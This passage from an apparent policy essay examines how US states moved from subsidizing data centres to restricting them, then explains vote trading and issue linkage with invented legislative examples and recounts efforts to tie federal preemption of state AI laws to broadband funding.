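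Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and found more of them in well-staffed legislatures under Democratic control, such as those of California and New York. Republican Texas and divided Virginia also ranked high. The count combines tax breaks and safety duties, so it can't show whether the two attract different coalitions. A better test would track how the same legislators vote on subsidizing an industry and later on restricting it. Several states have now subsidized data centres and then restricted them.

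## Data centres, from tax breaks to restrictions

In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main power grid. Less than a year earlier he had called Texas the AI epicentre of the United States (IBTimes UK, *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*). By August 2026 several other states had already cut the tax breaks they once used to attract data centres, and New York had stopped issuing some permits the largest ones need.

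### How the tax breaks grew

Operators replace a data centre's expensive servers every few years, so a sales tax waiver on equipment saves them a lot of money. Both states and towns competed for data centres, and their offers included property tax cuts, as AP (2026) describes. Thirty-seven states still have some form of exemption.

Virginia's tax break dates from 2008 and is due to run until 2035. It exempts operators from a 5.3 per cent tax on servers and software. Legislators expected it to cost up to $1.54 million a year, according to a state senator quoted in Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. The Senate now puts the loss at $1.6 billion a year.

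Texas followed in 2013 with a sales tax exemption. National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* sets out the terms. To qualify, a data centre needs at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years and 20 jobs that pay above the local average. For up to 15 years, its operator then doesn't have to pay the state's 6.25 per cent sales tax when it buys electricity, software or equipment such as servers, generators and cooling systems. The exemption lasts 20 years if the project brings $500 million of investment and 40 jobs. The first official estimate of the lost revenue was $14.6 million for the two-year 2014–15 budget. The estimate for 2028–29 is $3.3 billion.

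Texas has a $3.3 billion tax break for data centres, but nobody voted on that amount. The legislature wrote the criteria, and the comptroller, the state's chief tax official, certified each project that met them. By July 2026, 138 projects had qualified, 59 of them that year. Auditors had checked only 20 and found that six didn't meet the requirements.

The exemption had grown so large that it began to compete with other spending. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, hesitated to end it. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, responded by asking whether senators should cut teachers' raises, transit or childcare places instead. Taxpayers had been paying for the exemption all along, but Lucas could now name specific groups who would lose if it continued.

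### Repeals and compromises

Virginia's Senate voted in February 2026, with support from both parties, to end the exemption on 1 January 2027. The House of Delegates wanted to keep it and add clean-energy requirements, and Spanberger was wary of breaking commitments to companies that had already invested. The dispute held up the state budget for weeks. It ended in June with a compromise under which operators keep the exemption but pay the first statewide tax aimed at data centres' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

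In Texas, Abbott asked the legislature in June to repeal the exemption. Lawmakers filed at least five repeal bills on 9 November, the first day of filing for the 2027 session. By that evening, 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed one of them, SB 293. Under any of these bills, a campus that had not yet qualified for the exemption would owe $62.5 million in tax on $1 billion of equipment. The main disagreement is over the 138 projects that have already qualified. SB 293 would end their exemptions at once, according to its author, while a House bill, HB 167, would let them run out.

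Washington state did almost the opposite of HB 167. TechRadar's *'A self-inflicted hit'* reports that the state ended its tax exemption for replacement equipment in existing data centres but kept it for new ones. An operator can't move a finished building, so the state can tax upgrades to it with less risk while still competing for new projects. But companies may remember this when they choose their next site.

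Arizona's budget froze its tax exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). The governor of Illinois announced a two-year suspension. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a ban on new data centres but later signed a law that bars them from the state's business development incentives (McGuireWoods, 2026). *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) estimates that repeals could add more than 7 per cent to the cost of a project. That matters to a company choosing between two states, but it is probably too little to stop a company that badly needs the computing power from building.

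### Who pays for a power line

A utility recovers the cost of a power line from its customers over many years, and the state's commission decides what share households, shops and factories each pay. This worked reasonably well when no single customer used much of the power. But a large data centre can need as much power as a small city, and the utility has to start building before it knows whether the data centre will use all that power, or even open.

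Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and a substation for a data centre that reserves 300 megawatts (MW). The utility needs to recover $30 million a year from its customers. Its only other customers are 350,000 households, whose combined demand peaks at 700 MW. The data centre's share of the $30 million depends on the rule for dividing it and on how much power the data centre actually draws.

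| Rule | Data centre's actual demand | Data centre pays per year | Each household pays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers share the cost by peak demand | 300 MW | $9 million | $60 |
| Data centre pays $100,000 for each MW it uses | 300 MW | $30 million | $0 |
| The same | 100 MW | $10 million | $57 |
| The same, with a minimum bill at 85% of the reserved 300 MW | 100 MW | $25.5 million | $13 |
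| No contract, and the project is cancelled | 0 MW | $0 | $86 |

The minimum bill provides most of the protection for households. Without it, a rule that seems to charge the data centre for everything leaves them with two-thirds of the cost when the servers don't arrive. Virginia's commission set the minimum for Dominion's largest customers at 85 per cent of reserved demand for power lines and 60 per cent for generation. Texas regulators published a draft contract in November 2026 that combines a minimum bill with payment in advance. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, a large customer would pay the full cost of the facilities that connect it, plus a non-refundable contribution to the transmission equipment. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* lists new laws to protect other customers in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New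 Jersey.

President Trump has preferred to rely on promises from companies. In March 2026 large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pledged at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. The pledge does not change electricity tariffs. State commissions still set household rates and decide which upgrades a data centre caused, which is often what the parties disagree about. In Congress, a committee has advanced a Ratepayer Protection Act.

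### Do data centres raise household bills?

The industry's case depends on the existing grid, which the example above leaves out. Suppose that grid costs $70 million a year and each household pays $200. An upgrade for the data centre then raises the total to $100 million, which customers share according to their peak demand. If the data centre's share is 30 per cent, households still pay $70 million between them, or $200 each. Their bills would have fallen if the existing grid had cost more than $70 million, because the data centre would have taken on more of their old costs than it added in new ones, and would have risen if the upgrade had cost more than $30 million a year.

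There is evidence for both outcomes. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024. Most of that period came before the largest AI projects, and many grids then had spare capacity. Virginia's legislative audit commission concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their share at the time, but estimated that growth in their demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040.

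Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* cites a much more alarming figure from Bloomberg, whose analysis found that power prices in some areas rose by as much as 267 per cent between 2020 and 2025. This figure is for wholesale power in the worst-affected places, and wholesale power is only part of a household bill. Still, when generation is scarce, extra demand raises the wholesale price for every buyer, including utilities that serve no data centres, and a tariff for power lines can't prevent that.

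I don't expect one national answer to whether data centres raise bills, because the effect depends on how much spare capacity a grid has and on the contract terms the commission requires of the new customer.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the operator of its main grid, to audit every data centre waiting to connect. No project could move forward until they finished. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) attributes the audit to the requests ERCOT had received for about 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times its record peak demand, with some 90 per cent of that for data centres. Many of these projects will never be built. When ERCOT sorted its queue in September, it excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts of demand, from its first group study.

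The order covered all data centres in the queue, whatever their size or purpose, including those for ordinary cloud storage and cryptocurrency, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). ERCOT responded by postponing the group study and pausing approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The order did not apply in the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. A data centre that generates all its own power, usually from on-site gas turbines, could probably avoid it too.

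On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on state environmental permits for data centres. That pause ended on 16 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a planned $24 billion data centre. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT was due to report its findings on 10 December.

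The audit got companies to answer questions. Texas regulators had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. In the audit, 95 per cent of projects responded once a grid connection depended on answering. However, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had indicated that they might let the public see their answers. Without public answers, it is also hard to check opponents' claims about water.

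### Moratoria in New York and elsewhere

Town and county governments began to restrict data centres well before governors did. *Moratorium Nation* counts at least 222 moratoria on infrastructure, local and otherwise, across 30 states by April 2026. Most were on data centres, and the rest were on projects such as solar farms and battery storage.

 

*Moratorium Nation* (2026) attributes the moratoria on data centres to developers building faster than local governments could write rules. Loudoun County, at the centre of Virginia's data-centre industry, voted in September to pause new applications. In Monterey Park, California, 88 per cent of voters approved a permanent ban.

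New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul rejected the idea in May 2026 but ordered one on 14 July. Her order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more, unless the application was already complete. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education are exempt. The order lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline.

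The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, with a limit of 20 MW and a separate class of electricity rates for large data centres. The bill was on its way to Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's version. The companies may simply have chosen the milder restriction because they expected to face one or the other.

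Republicans have moved in the same direction. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire backed a moratorium in September after residents of two towns opposed projects there, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch of proposed data* (2026).

### Jobs, tax revenue and national competition

The industry defends its tax exemption partly by pointing to the other taxes that data centres generate. A study commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, its trade group, found that data centres had generated $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes in Texas in 2024. In Virginia they bring local governments more than $2 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026). This revenue counts in favour of the exemption only if the data centres would have gone elsewhere without it. Scott Surovell,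 a Virginia senator who supports repeal, welcomes the local revenue but thinks most of it would come without the exemption.

The jobs figures are weaker. Virginia's operators reported 1,610 net new jobs in the 2025 fiscal year and $33.2 billion of tax-free purchases. At 5.3 per cent, the tax on those purchases would have been about $1.8 billion, or roughly $1.1 million for each job. The actual cost per job is lower, because this estimate excludes construction workers, who hold most of the jobs the industry creates, and because some of the purchases would not have been made if they were taxed, but even a quarter of the estimate would be high.

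Industry supporters also appeal to competition with other countries. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that a moratorium could push data centres overseas (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). This is a better argument against a national ban than against a state one, because a company that gives up on New York can build in another state, and the United States loses at most some time.

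Opponents worry about bills, water, noise, the loss of land and pollution from gas generators. More than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in New York to oppose a 300 MW project, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Some of these harms, such as generator noise, are easier to establish than the effect on bills because neighbours can observe them directly.

### The four signs

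Data centres now show all four signs of a change of arena, though some more clearly than others. The losers have organized, with residents packing town meetings and national groups such as Food & Water Watch supporting them. The issue has also moved from development agencies and tax offices to utility commissions, budget committees, governors and ballots.

The votes are harder to interpret. In Virginia, the exemption divided Democrats, which is good evidence that the disagreement was about the exemption and not about party. In Texas, the bill to repeal that state's exemption has so much support in the Senate that the consensus seems to have reversed rather than split.

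Elections are also weak evidence. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium, but Democrats won governorships in many states that day. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 2 per cent of likely voters in New York named AI data centres as their most important issue. In a national NBC exit poll, however, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice.

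The clearest evidence concerns separability. ERCOT's group study was meant to work out how much power each project could have when all of them drew on the same grid. The order of events in Texas also fits Lowi's theory, since scarcity came before the widest conflict. The queue was about 63 gigawatts in late 2024, the legislature passed a law on large customers' connection costs in 2025, and the pause and the repeal bills came in 2026.

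The tax exemption fits less well, because it was still separable when legislators turned against it. Its total cost had grown, but the fight over electricity probably mattered too, since it gave people a reason to ask why the state was subsidizing data centres. Surovell linked the two issues when he argued that repeal would help taxpayers who already faced high utility bills.

### Do limits on data centres limit frontier AI?

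Training a frontier model takes a lot of electricity, so a rule that delays large data centres can delay the growth of compute. The effect could be substantial if many states with available power acted together. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would halt new data centres across the country (S&P Global, 2026). This would at least prevent companies from avoiding the restriction by moving to another state. The bill has not become law.

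Developers can get around state limits in many ways. They can build in another state or abroad, generate their own power, or rent servers in existing data centres. They can also shift compute from serving customers to training, or find methods that need less compute. A moratorium also does not address dangerous models that companies have already trained.

A data centre's size in megawatts is also a poor guide to what it is used for. A 50 MW site could run roughly 35,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, the site would perform 10^26 operations in about 80 days. A data centre just small enough to fall outside New York's order could therefore train a model above California's compute threshold in under three months, and faster with newer chips. The order would block a much larger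 site even if it only stored photographs.

None of the enacted rules discussed above sets safety conditions for the models a data centre trains or runs. The Texas audit has more than 250 questions, but the governor's list of required information covers money, power, water, neighbours and ownership. New York's order concerns the grid and the environment.

A state could add such a condition. Frontier developers can't easily do without electricity, so controlling grid connections gives a government more leverage over them than offering free computing time does. Legislators already use that leverage for other purposes. New York's bill would require builders to pay prevailing wages, take on apprentices and use American iron and steel, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

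Hochul treated data centres and AI safety as separate issues. On the day she ordered the moratorium, she also announced a new state office through which frontier developers will be able to report critical safety incidents under the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). The reporting duties apply to developers regardless of where their data centres are.

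## How vote trading and issue linkage work

Governor Hochul could order a moratorium on data centres and announce an AI safety office on the same day because neither step needed another vote in the legislature. Legislators rarely have that freedom. A member who wants safety duties for AI developers has to find a majority, and many of the votes she needs belong to colleagues who care more about something else. She can promise to vote for what they want if they vote for what she wants, which is called vote trading, or logrolling. Supporters of federal preemption tried something similar when they offered children's safety laws in return for votes.

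Issue linkage is broader than vote trading. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defined it for states as making one's action on an issue depend on what another state does about a different issue. Governments do this when they link policy on chips to policy on rare earths. A governor and a legislature can also link issues, as can two chambers of one legislature.

A vote trade is an unusual kind of linkage because, under majority rule, two blocs that form a majority can impose their bargain on everyone else. When two governments negotiate, each can refuse, so a deal normally has to leave both better off than they expect to be without it. But the power to refuse gives limited protection, because one government can threaten to make the other worse off if there is no deal.

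### Why legislators trade

In *Problems of Majority Voting*, Tullock (1959) built the theory of vote trading around a township of farmers. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) reworked it in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. In the example, a hundred farmers share the cost of maintaining local roads, and each road serves only four or five of them. If the farmers vote on one repair at a time and think only of themselves, every repair fails by about 95 votes to 5. So the farmers on each road bargain with those on other roads until they have 51 votes.

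The roads now get repaired, but to a higher standard than anyone would choose if they had to pay the full cost. The 51 members of the winning coalition pay only $51 of a $100 repair, and the other 49 farmers pay the rest. The coalition can therefore gain from repairs worth only $60 each. Weingast's argument for giving every district a project assumed that the projects were worth more than they cost, but the farmers' bargaining doesn't ensure that.

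Buchanan and Tullock still thought that some trading was desirable. In a simple vote, a person who mildly favours a measure counts as much as one who desperately opposes it. Trading lets a minority with strong preferences give up something it cares less about to win on the issue it cares about most. They also noticed that trading needs a fairly small group that votes openly on a series of measures. In a referendum with a secret ballot, nobody can check whether a partner kept the bargain. Political parties can do something similar on voters' behalf by offering a platform in which each group finds one promise it badly wants, which Buchanan and Tullock called implicit logrolling.

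### An example with six bills

Suppose a legislature has three blocs of equal size. The energy bloc wants more data centres, the labour bloc wants to protect workers, and the safety bloc wants to reduce the risks from frontier models. Each bloc sponsors two bills. The bills are plausible, but the blocs and numbers are invented.

| Blocs that trade | First bloc's bill | Second bloc's bill |
|---|---|---|
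| Energy and labour | Faster permits for power lines to data centres | A retraining fund for workers who lose jobs to AI |
| Energy and safety | A tax credit for on-site generators | Mandatory testing of frontier models |
| Labour and safety | Advance notice of layoffs caused by AI | Protection for whistleblowers at AI developers |

Each bill gives its sponsor a gain of *g* and each of the other two blocs a loss of *l*. Without trading, each bill fails by one bloc to two. When two blocs trade votes, both their bills pass. Each partner gains *g* from its own bill and loses *l* from the other's, for a total of *g* − *l*, while the bloc outside the trade loses 2*l*. If all three pairs trade, each bloc joins two trades and is outside the third, so it ends with 2(*g* − *l*) − 2*l*, or 2*g* − 4*l*.

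The next table sets *g* at 5 and gives the running totals for the energy, labour and safety blocs, in that order.

| Trades completed | If *l* = 2 | If *l* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Energy with labour | 3, 3, −4 | 2, 2, −6 |
| Then energy with safety | 6, −1, −1 | 4, −4, −4 |
| Then labour with safety | 2, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −2 |

Both partners gain from every trade in both columns. But when outsiders lose 3 from each bill, all three blocs end up 2 worse off than if nobody had traded. Two blocs will trade whenever *g* is more than *l*, but all three blocs benefit overall only if *g* is more than twice *l*.

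Refusing to trade doesn't help. If the safety bloc stays out on principle, the other two still trade and it ends up with −6. All three could promise not to trade, which would leave each at 0, but then any two could gain by breaking the promise.

This is a version of the paradox that Riker and Brams (1973) set out in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. Their own example works in the opposite direction. All six bills would pass without trading, and each trade defeats two of them, as Casella and Macé (2020) explain in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*. Each of the three voters starts with a payoff of 2 and ends with 0.

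Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading probably did good on balance and that the harm came when everybody traded. In the invented example, with *l* at 3, even the first trade does net harm, because the outsider loses 6 and the partners gain only 4 between them. Later trades spread the loss more widely.

Riker and Brams also found that a trade can change the results to both partners' benefit only if each side includes a decisive vote. A senator may be willing to give up a great deal for AI safety, but she has no decisive vote to offer in return if her party already has enough votes on every other issue.

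### Linking issues when each side can refuse

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known attempts at linkage looked like powerful countries using their strength on one issue to win on another. They argued that linkage could also work like ordinary trade, with each side giving up what it valued less.

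Suppose one government would gain 5 from joint testing of frontier models, while a second would lose 2 because the tests would expose its companies' secrets. The second government would gain 5 from having its cloud-computing firms admitted to the first one's market, while the first would lose 2. (These numbers are also invented.) Each proposal fails on its own because one government would lose. If the governments agree to both, each gains 3.

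*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) describes how President Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports between 1969 and 1972 by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. But Nixon refused to link security and trade with Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong, although they also threatened the American textile industry. Musgrave attributes this to the president's power to choose which issues go into a package, which Congress and the foreign government can only accept or reject. He concludes that a president's power to keep issues apart may matter more than the power to join them.

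The political scientist Ernst Haas studied why people see two issues as connected. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), he argued that new knowledge changes what governments want and so changes where they draw the boundaries between issues. He distinguished tactical links, which negotiators make for bargaining purposes, from "substantive" ones, which rest on a shared understanding of how the issues affect each other. Electricity and computing power have a substantive link, since chips need electricity to run. A link between model testing and access to a cloud market is mostly tactical, since either side could drop it without changing its mind about AI.

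### When another issue destroys the deal

The zone of possible agreement is the range of terms that both sides would accept. Sebenius (1983) argues in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but can also shrink or destroy it.

In the example of the two governments, the deal on testing and cloud computing gives each of them 3. If they can also pay each other money, either could pay up to 3 and still gain, so the zone is 6 wide. Now suppose the first government insists that the second also repeal a tax on digital services. Repeal is worth 1 to the first government and costs the second 4. Without a payment, the second government ends with −1 and refuses. A deal is now possible only if the first government pays between 1 and 4, so the zone has shrunk from 6 to 3. If repeal costs the second government 8, it needs a payment of more than 5, but the first won't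 pay more than 4. No payment is acceptable to both, so they lose the testing agreement as well.

Adding an issue shrinks the zone of possible agreement whenever one side loses more from it than the other gains. Negotiators would then do better to leave it out, but they can't always. One government may have promised its own companies that it would get a tax repealed, or it may be bluffing when it insists on repeal. Adding an issue can also bring in more people with the power to object. If a safety bill gains a clause on electricity prices, it may need the approval of an energy committee that had no interest in model testing.

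Something like this happened with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Between 1973 and 1982, governments negotiated over navigation, fishing and seabed mining as a single package. Haas called this "premature" because the issues had little in common except the sea. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes him, disputes this. Most governments accepted the package in 1982. The United States liked the navigation rules but refused to sign, mainly because of the seabed mining rules. The convention took effect in 1994 after a further agreement rewrote the mining rules, but the United States has still not ratified it.

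### Splitting a majority

A new issue can also break up a winning coalition. William Riker made this a central theme of his later work, arguing that a side that keeps losing on one question should look for another that divides the winners. His main American example was slavery. After losing to the Democrats for years on economic questions, their opponents used slavery before the Civil War to set northern Democrats against southern ones.

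Suppose 55 of 100 legislators support a federal AI bill and 45 oppose it. Fifteen of the supporters worry about household electricity bills. An opponent proposes an amendment that would make data centre operators pay for all the new power stations they need. The 45 opponents and the 15 worried supporters pass it by 60 votes to 40. The remaining 40 supporters would rather have no law than one with this amendment, so on the final vote they join the 45 opponents and the bill fails by 85 votes to 15.

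The 15 could anticipate this and vote against the amendment, but they would then have to explain to their voters why they opposed making data centres pay. Political scientists call such a proposal a killer amendment, and these seem rarer than the theory suggests. John Wilkerson looked for cases in the US Congress and reported in 1999 that such amendments almost never killed a bill.

Vote trades are open to a similar attack. In the six-bill example with *l* at 3, the first trade gives the energy and labour blocs 2 each and the safety bloc −6. Suppose the safety bloc proposes keeping labour's retraining fund but dropping energy's faster permits. Labour would then have 5 instead of 2, and safety −3 instead of −6, so both would prefer this. But energy and safety would prefer to defeat the retraining fund as well, which would return everyone to 0. Energy and labour would then have a reason to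 make their original trade again. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, proved that the same preferences that make vote trading possible also produce such cycles.

### What makes a trade hold

A vote trade is safest when both halves pass in one bill. The American farm coalition learned to do this over about a decade. On the same day in April 1964, the House of Representatives voted separately to pass a food stamp bill that urban members wanted and a wheat and cotton bill that rural members wanted. Since 1973 Congress has usually put food stamps and farm subsidies in the same law, so a member who dislikes one can't vote against it without endangering the other.

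A single vote on a large enough package can prevent the losses in the six-bill example. If the legislature votes on all six bills at once when *l* is 3, every bloc sees that it would lose 2, and the package fails. When *l* is 2, every bloc gains and the package passes.

This depends on who decides what goes into the package. Casella and Macé describe a model by Câmara and Eguia with three voters and three proposals, each worth 3 to a different voter and −2 to each of the other two. Voters reject the proposals whether they consider them separately or all together. But suppose an agenda-setter, who decides what comes to a vote, cuts each proposal in half and writes three bills, each combining half of one proposal with half of another. Each bill gives two voters a gain of 0.5 and the third a loss of 2, so all three bills pass and every voter ends up 1 worse off. Legislators need an agenda-setter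 who can keep others from taking a deal apart but won't use that power against them.

In practice, a party leader or committee chair usually enforces the trade, and can limit amendments and refuse to schedule one partner's bill until the other's is safe. Trading through leaders can also work better than an open market. In an experiment by Casella, Palfrey and Turban, participants sold votes for money. Trading through the leaders of the two sides improved on no trading at all, while an open market could leave the group worse off because the minority bought enough votes to win too often.

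Repeated dealing helps when the two halves of a trade can't pass together. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that whoever moves first has to trust the other. Suppose two legislators trade once every session. In each trade, the second gains *g* from her own bill and loses *l* from the other's, and this session her bill has already passed. Breaking her word now saves her *l*, but it ends the trading and loses her *g* − *l* in every later session. If *p* is the chance after each session that both will be there for another, she can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) more sessions. She does at least as well by keeping her word when (*g* − *l*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) is at least *l*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *l*/*g*. With *g* at 5, she needs at least a 40 per cent chance of another session if *l* is 2 and a 60 per cent chance if *l* is 3. This leaves out the damage to her reputation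 with everyone else, which may matter more to her than the bill in a small legislature.

A deal is also less likely to succeed when more people can block it. If a package needs three approvals and each is 90 per cent likely, its chance of success is 73 per cent. If it needs eight, the chance is 43 per cent. These figures assume that the decisions are independent, but in reality one prominent refusal tends to encourage others.

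Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, found evidence that formal arrangements can make linkage more credible. She examined American trade negotiations with Japan and Europe from 1970 to 1999. Japan and Europe both protected their farmers, but opened their farm markets further when the negotiating framework tied agriculture to industrial goods. Industrial exporters then had a reason to oppose farm protection at home.

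### Two chambers and two years

A senator can promise a vote only in the Senate. If the measure she wants in return passes there, the House can still amend it or never take it up, and by then she may have already cast her own vote. The Republican senators who voted for the chip bill in 2022 likewise couldn't take back their votes when Democrats revived their climate bill.

Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, had a similar experience with that climate bill. He gave it the vote it needed in August 2022, after Democratic leaders promised him a separate law to speed up permits for pipelines and power lines. Once the climate bill had passed, he could no longer withhold his vote to hold them to the promise. The leaders tried to keep it, but many House Democrats disliked the permitting measure, and most Senate Republicans did not want to do Manchin a favour. In December the measure got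 47 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

A vote trade carried out over two years spans an election. Bills that haven't passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and some members who made promises may have lost their seats. Even a promise written into law can fail if it depends on money, because one Congress can authorize a programme and the next can decline to fund it. The safety bloc in the six-bill example would therefore be unwise to vote for tax credits this year in return for a promise of mandatory testing after the next election.

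### Experiments and roll calls

*Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017) reports the most detailed experiment on exchanging one vote for another. In it, 85 Columbia University students formed committees of five, which voted on two or three issues at a time. Each student started with one vote on every issue and could see on a screen what each result was worth to everybody in the committee. A student could post an offer of a vote on one issue for a vote on another, and another student could accept it. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade. The computer then cast all the votes, and the students earned money according to the results.

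Nearly all the committees traded (96 per cent), usually two or three times. Casella and Palfrey tested whether trading would stop at a point where no two students could both gain from another exchange. Riker and Brams had suspected that it might continue in an endless cycle. Casella and Palfrey had shown that, in theory, it can't if the partners always gain, because each exchange moves a decisive vote to someone who cares more about that issue, and this can happen only a limited number of times. In the experiment, trading ended at such a point in 76 per cent of rounds with two issues and 64 per cent of rounds with three. Random trading often reaches a stopping point too, but the students came closer to one than random trading did.

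The students also ended up with more votes on the issues where the theory predicted they would, and fewer on those where it predicted they would sell. But most of the trades did not immediately benefit both partners. Students often collected votes on their favourite issues even when the extra votes changed nothing, perhaps to protect themselves against later trades. The final decisions were often the same as they would have been without trading.

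These students could not break a promise, because the software transferred the votes at once. In experiments that Casella and Macé review, Fischbacher and Schudy removed that protection. Their participants voted openly on a series of issues and could only hope that others would return a favour. Some did, but issues that came up early passed more often than those that came up late, and participants who controlled the order put their own issues first. The same weakness that Manchin discovered appeared within a single laboratory session. According to *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, a 1980 experiment by McKelvey and Ordeshook found that the losses in Riker and Brams' examples also occur among real people.

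Evidence from legislatures is harder to interpret because trades leave few records. Casella and Palfrey mention three approaches. David Mayhew's 1966 book examined farm bills in the House. In two studies from the 1990s, Thomas Stratmann looked for roll calls in which members voted against their constituents' interests and attributed a substantial share of those votes to trading. Guerrero and Matter (2016) searched voting and bill sponsorship records for pairs of legislators who repeatedly supported each other.

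All of these studies have to infer bargains that the researchers could not observe. Two members who support each other's bills may have made a deal, or they may be friends who agree about most things. A member who votes against her district's interests may be following her party rather than keeping a bargain. The studies could also miss many trades, since committees often settle them while writing a bill, before any vote is recorded. It seems safe to say that American legislators trade votes, but there is no reliable figure for how often.

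### Why rules are harder to trade than grants

Buchanan and Tullock expected trading to flourish where the benefits of a measure are more concentrated than its costs. Grants fit this description well. A $50 million AI laboratory matters a great deal to the district that gets it and costs each of the 435 House districts about $115,000, or 15 cents a resident. A member who votes for another district's laboratory gives up almost nothing. In the notation above, *l* is tiny compared with *g*, so two members can trade without much trust in each other.

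The few developers who would pay for mandatory testing of frontier models can break up the coalition behind the rule by making one of its partners a better offer, perhaps a new data centre or support for another bill. In the township, the 49 farmers outside the winning coalition could do the same by promising two of its members very good roads. But taxpayers who each lose 15 cents have so little at stake that they are unlikely to organize a counter-offer against a laboratory.

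A rule is also hard to divide. A leader who needs five more votes for a spending bill can add five more laboratories without taking any away from the districts that already have one. But a testing duty applies to every developer above the compute threshold, and no member can direct a share of it to their district. Legislators may win votes by raising the threshold, delaying the start date or lowering the penalties, but the safety bloc then gives up parts of the rule it wanted. It may do better to leave the rule alone and add a grant, as California did when it put CalCompute in its frontier safety act.

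## Attempts to trade for federal preemption of state AI laws

President Trump and much of the technology industry want Congress to displace state AI laws. They have never had enough votes to pass preemption on its own, so since 2025 their allies have tied it to broadband grants, the annual defence bill, children's safety laws and federal safety rules for frontier models. None of these attempts had produced a law by early December 2026.

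### Broadband money and the moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. It offered the states nothing in return. The bill, which was mainly about taxes and social spending, passed by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

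The Senate was using budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. A ban on state AI laws would have no such effect by itself, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal funding. He tied it to BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to bring broadband to places without it, and added $500 million for AI infrastructure. A state would have to refrain from regulating AI for ten years to receive the money.

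Cruz's first version seemed to put each state's entire share of BEAD funding at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what reconciliation may include, asked him to limit the condition to the new $500 million. He said he had, but Democrats argued that the wording still covered the older funds. Divided among fifty states, $500 million is $10 million each, which California or New York could easily do without. The narrower condition that best fit the Senate's rules therefore gave the states most active on AI little reason to comply.

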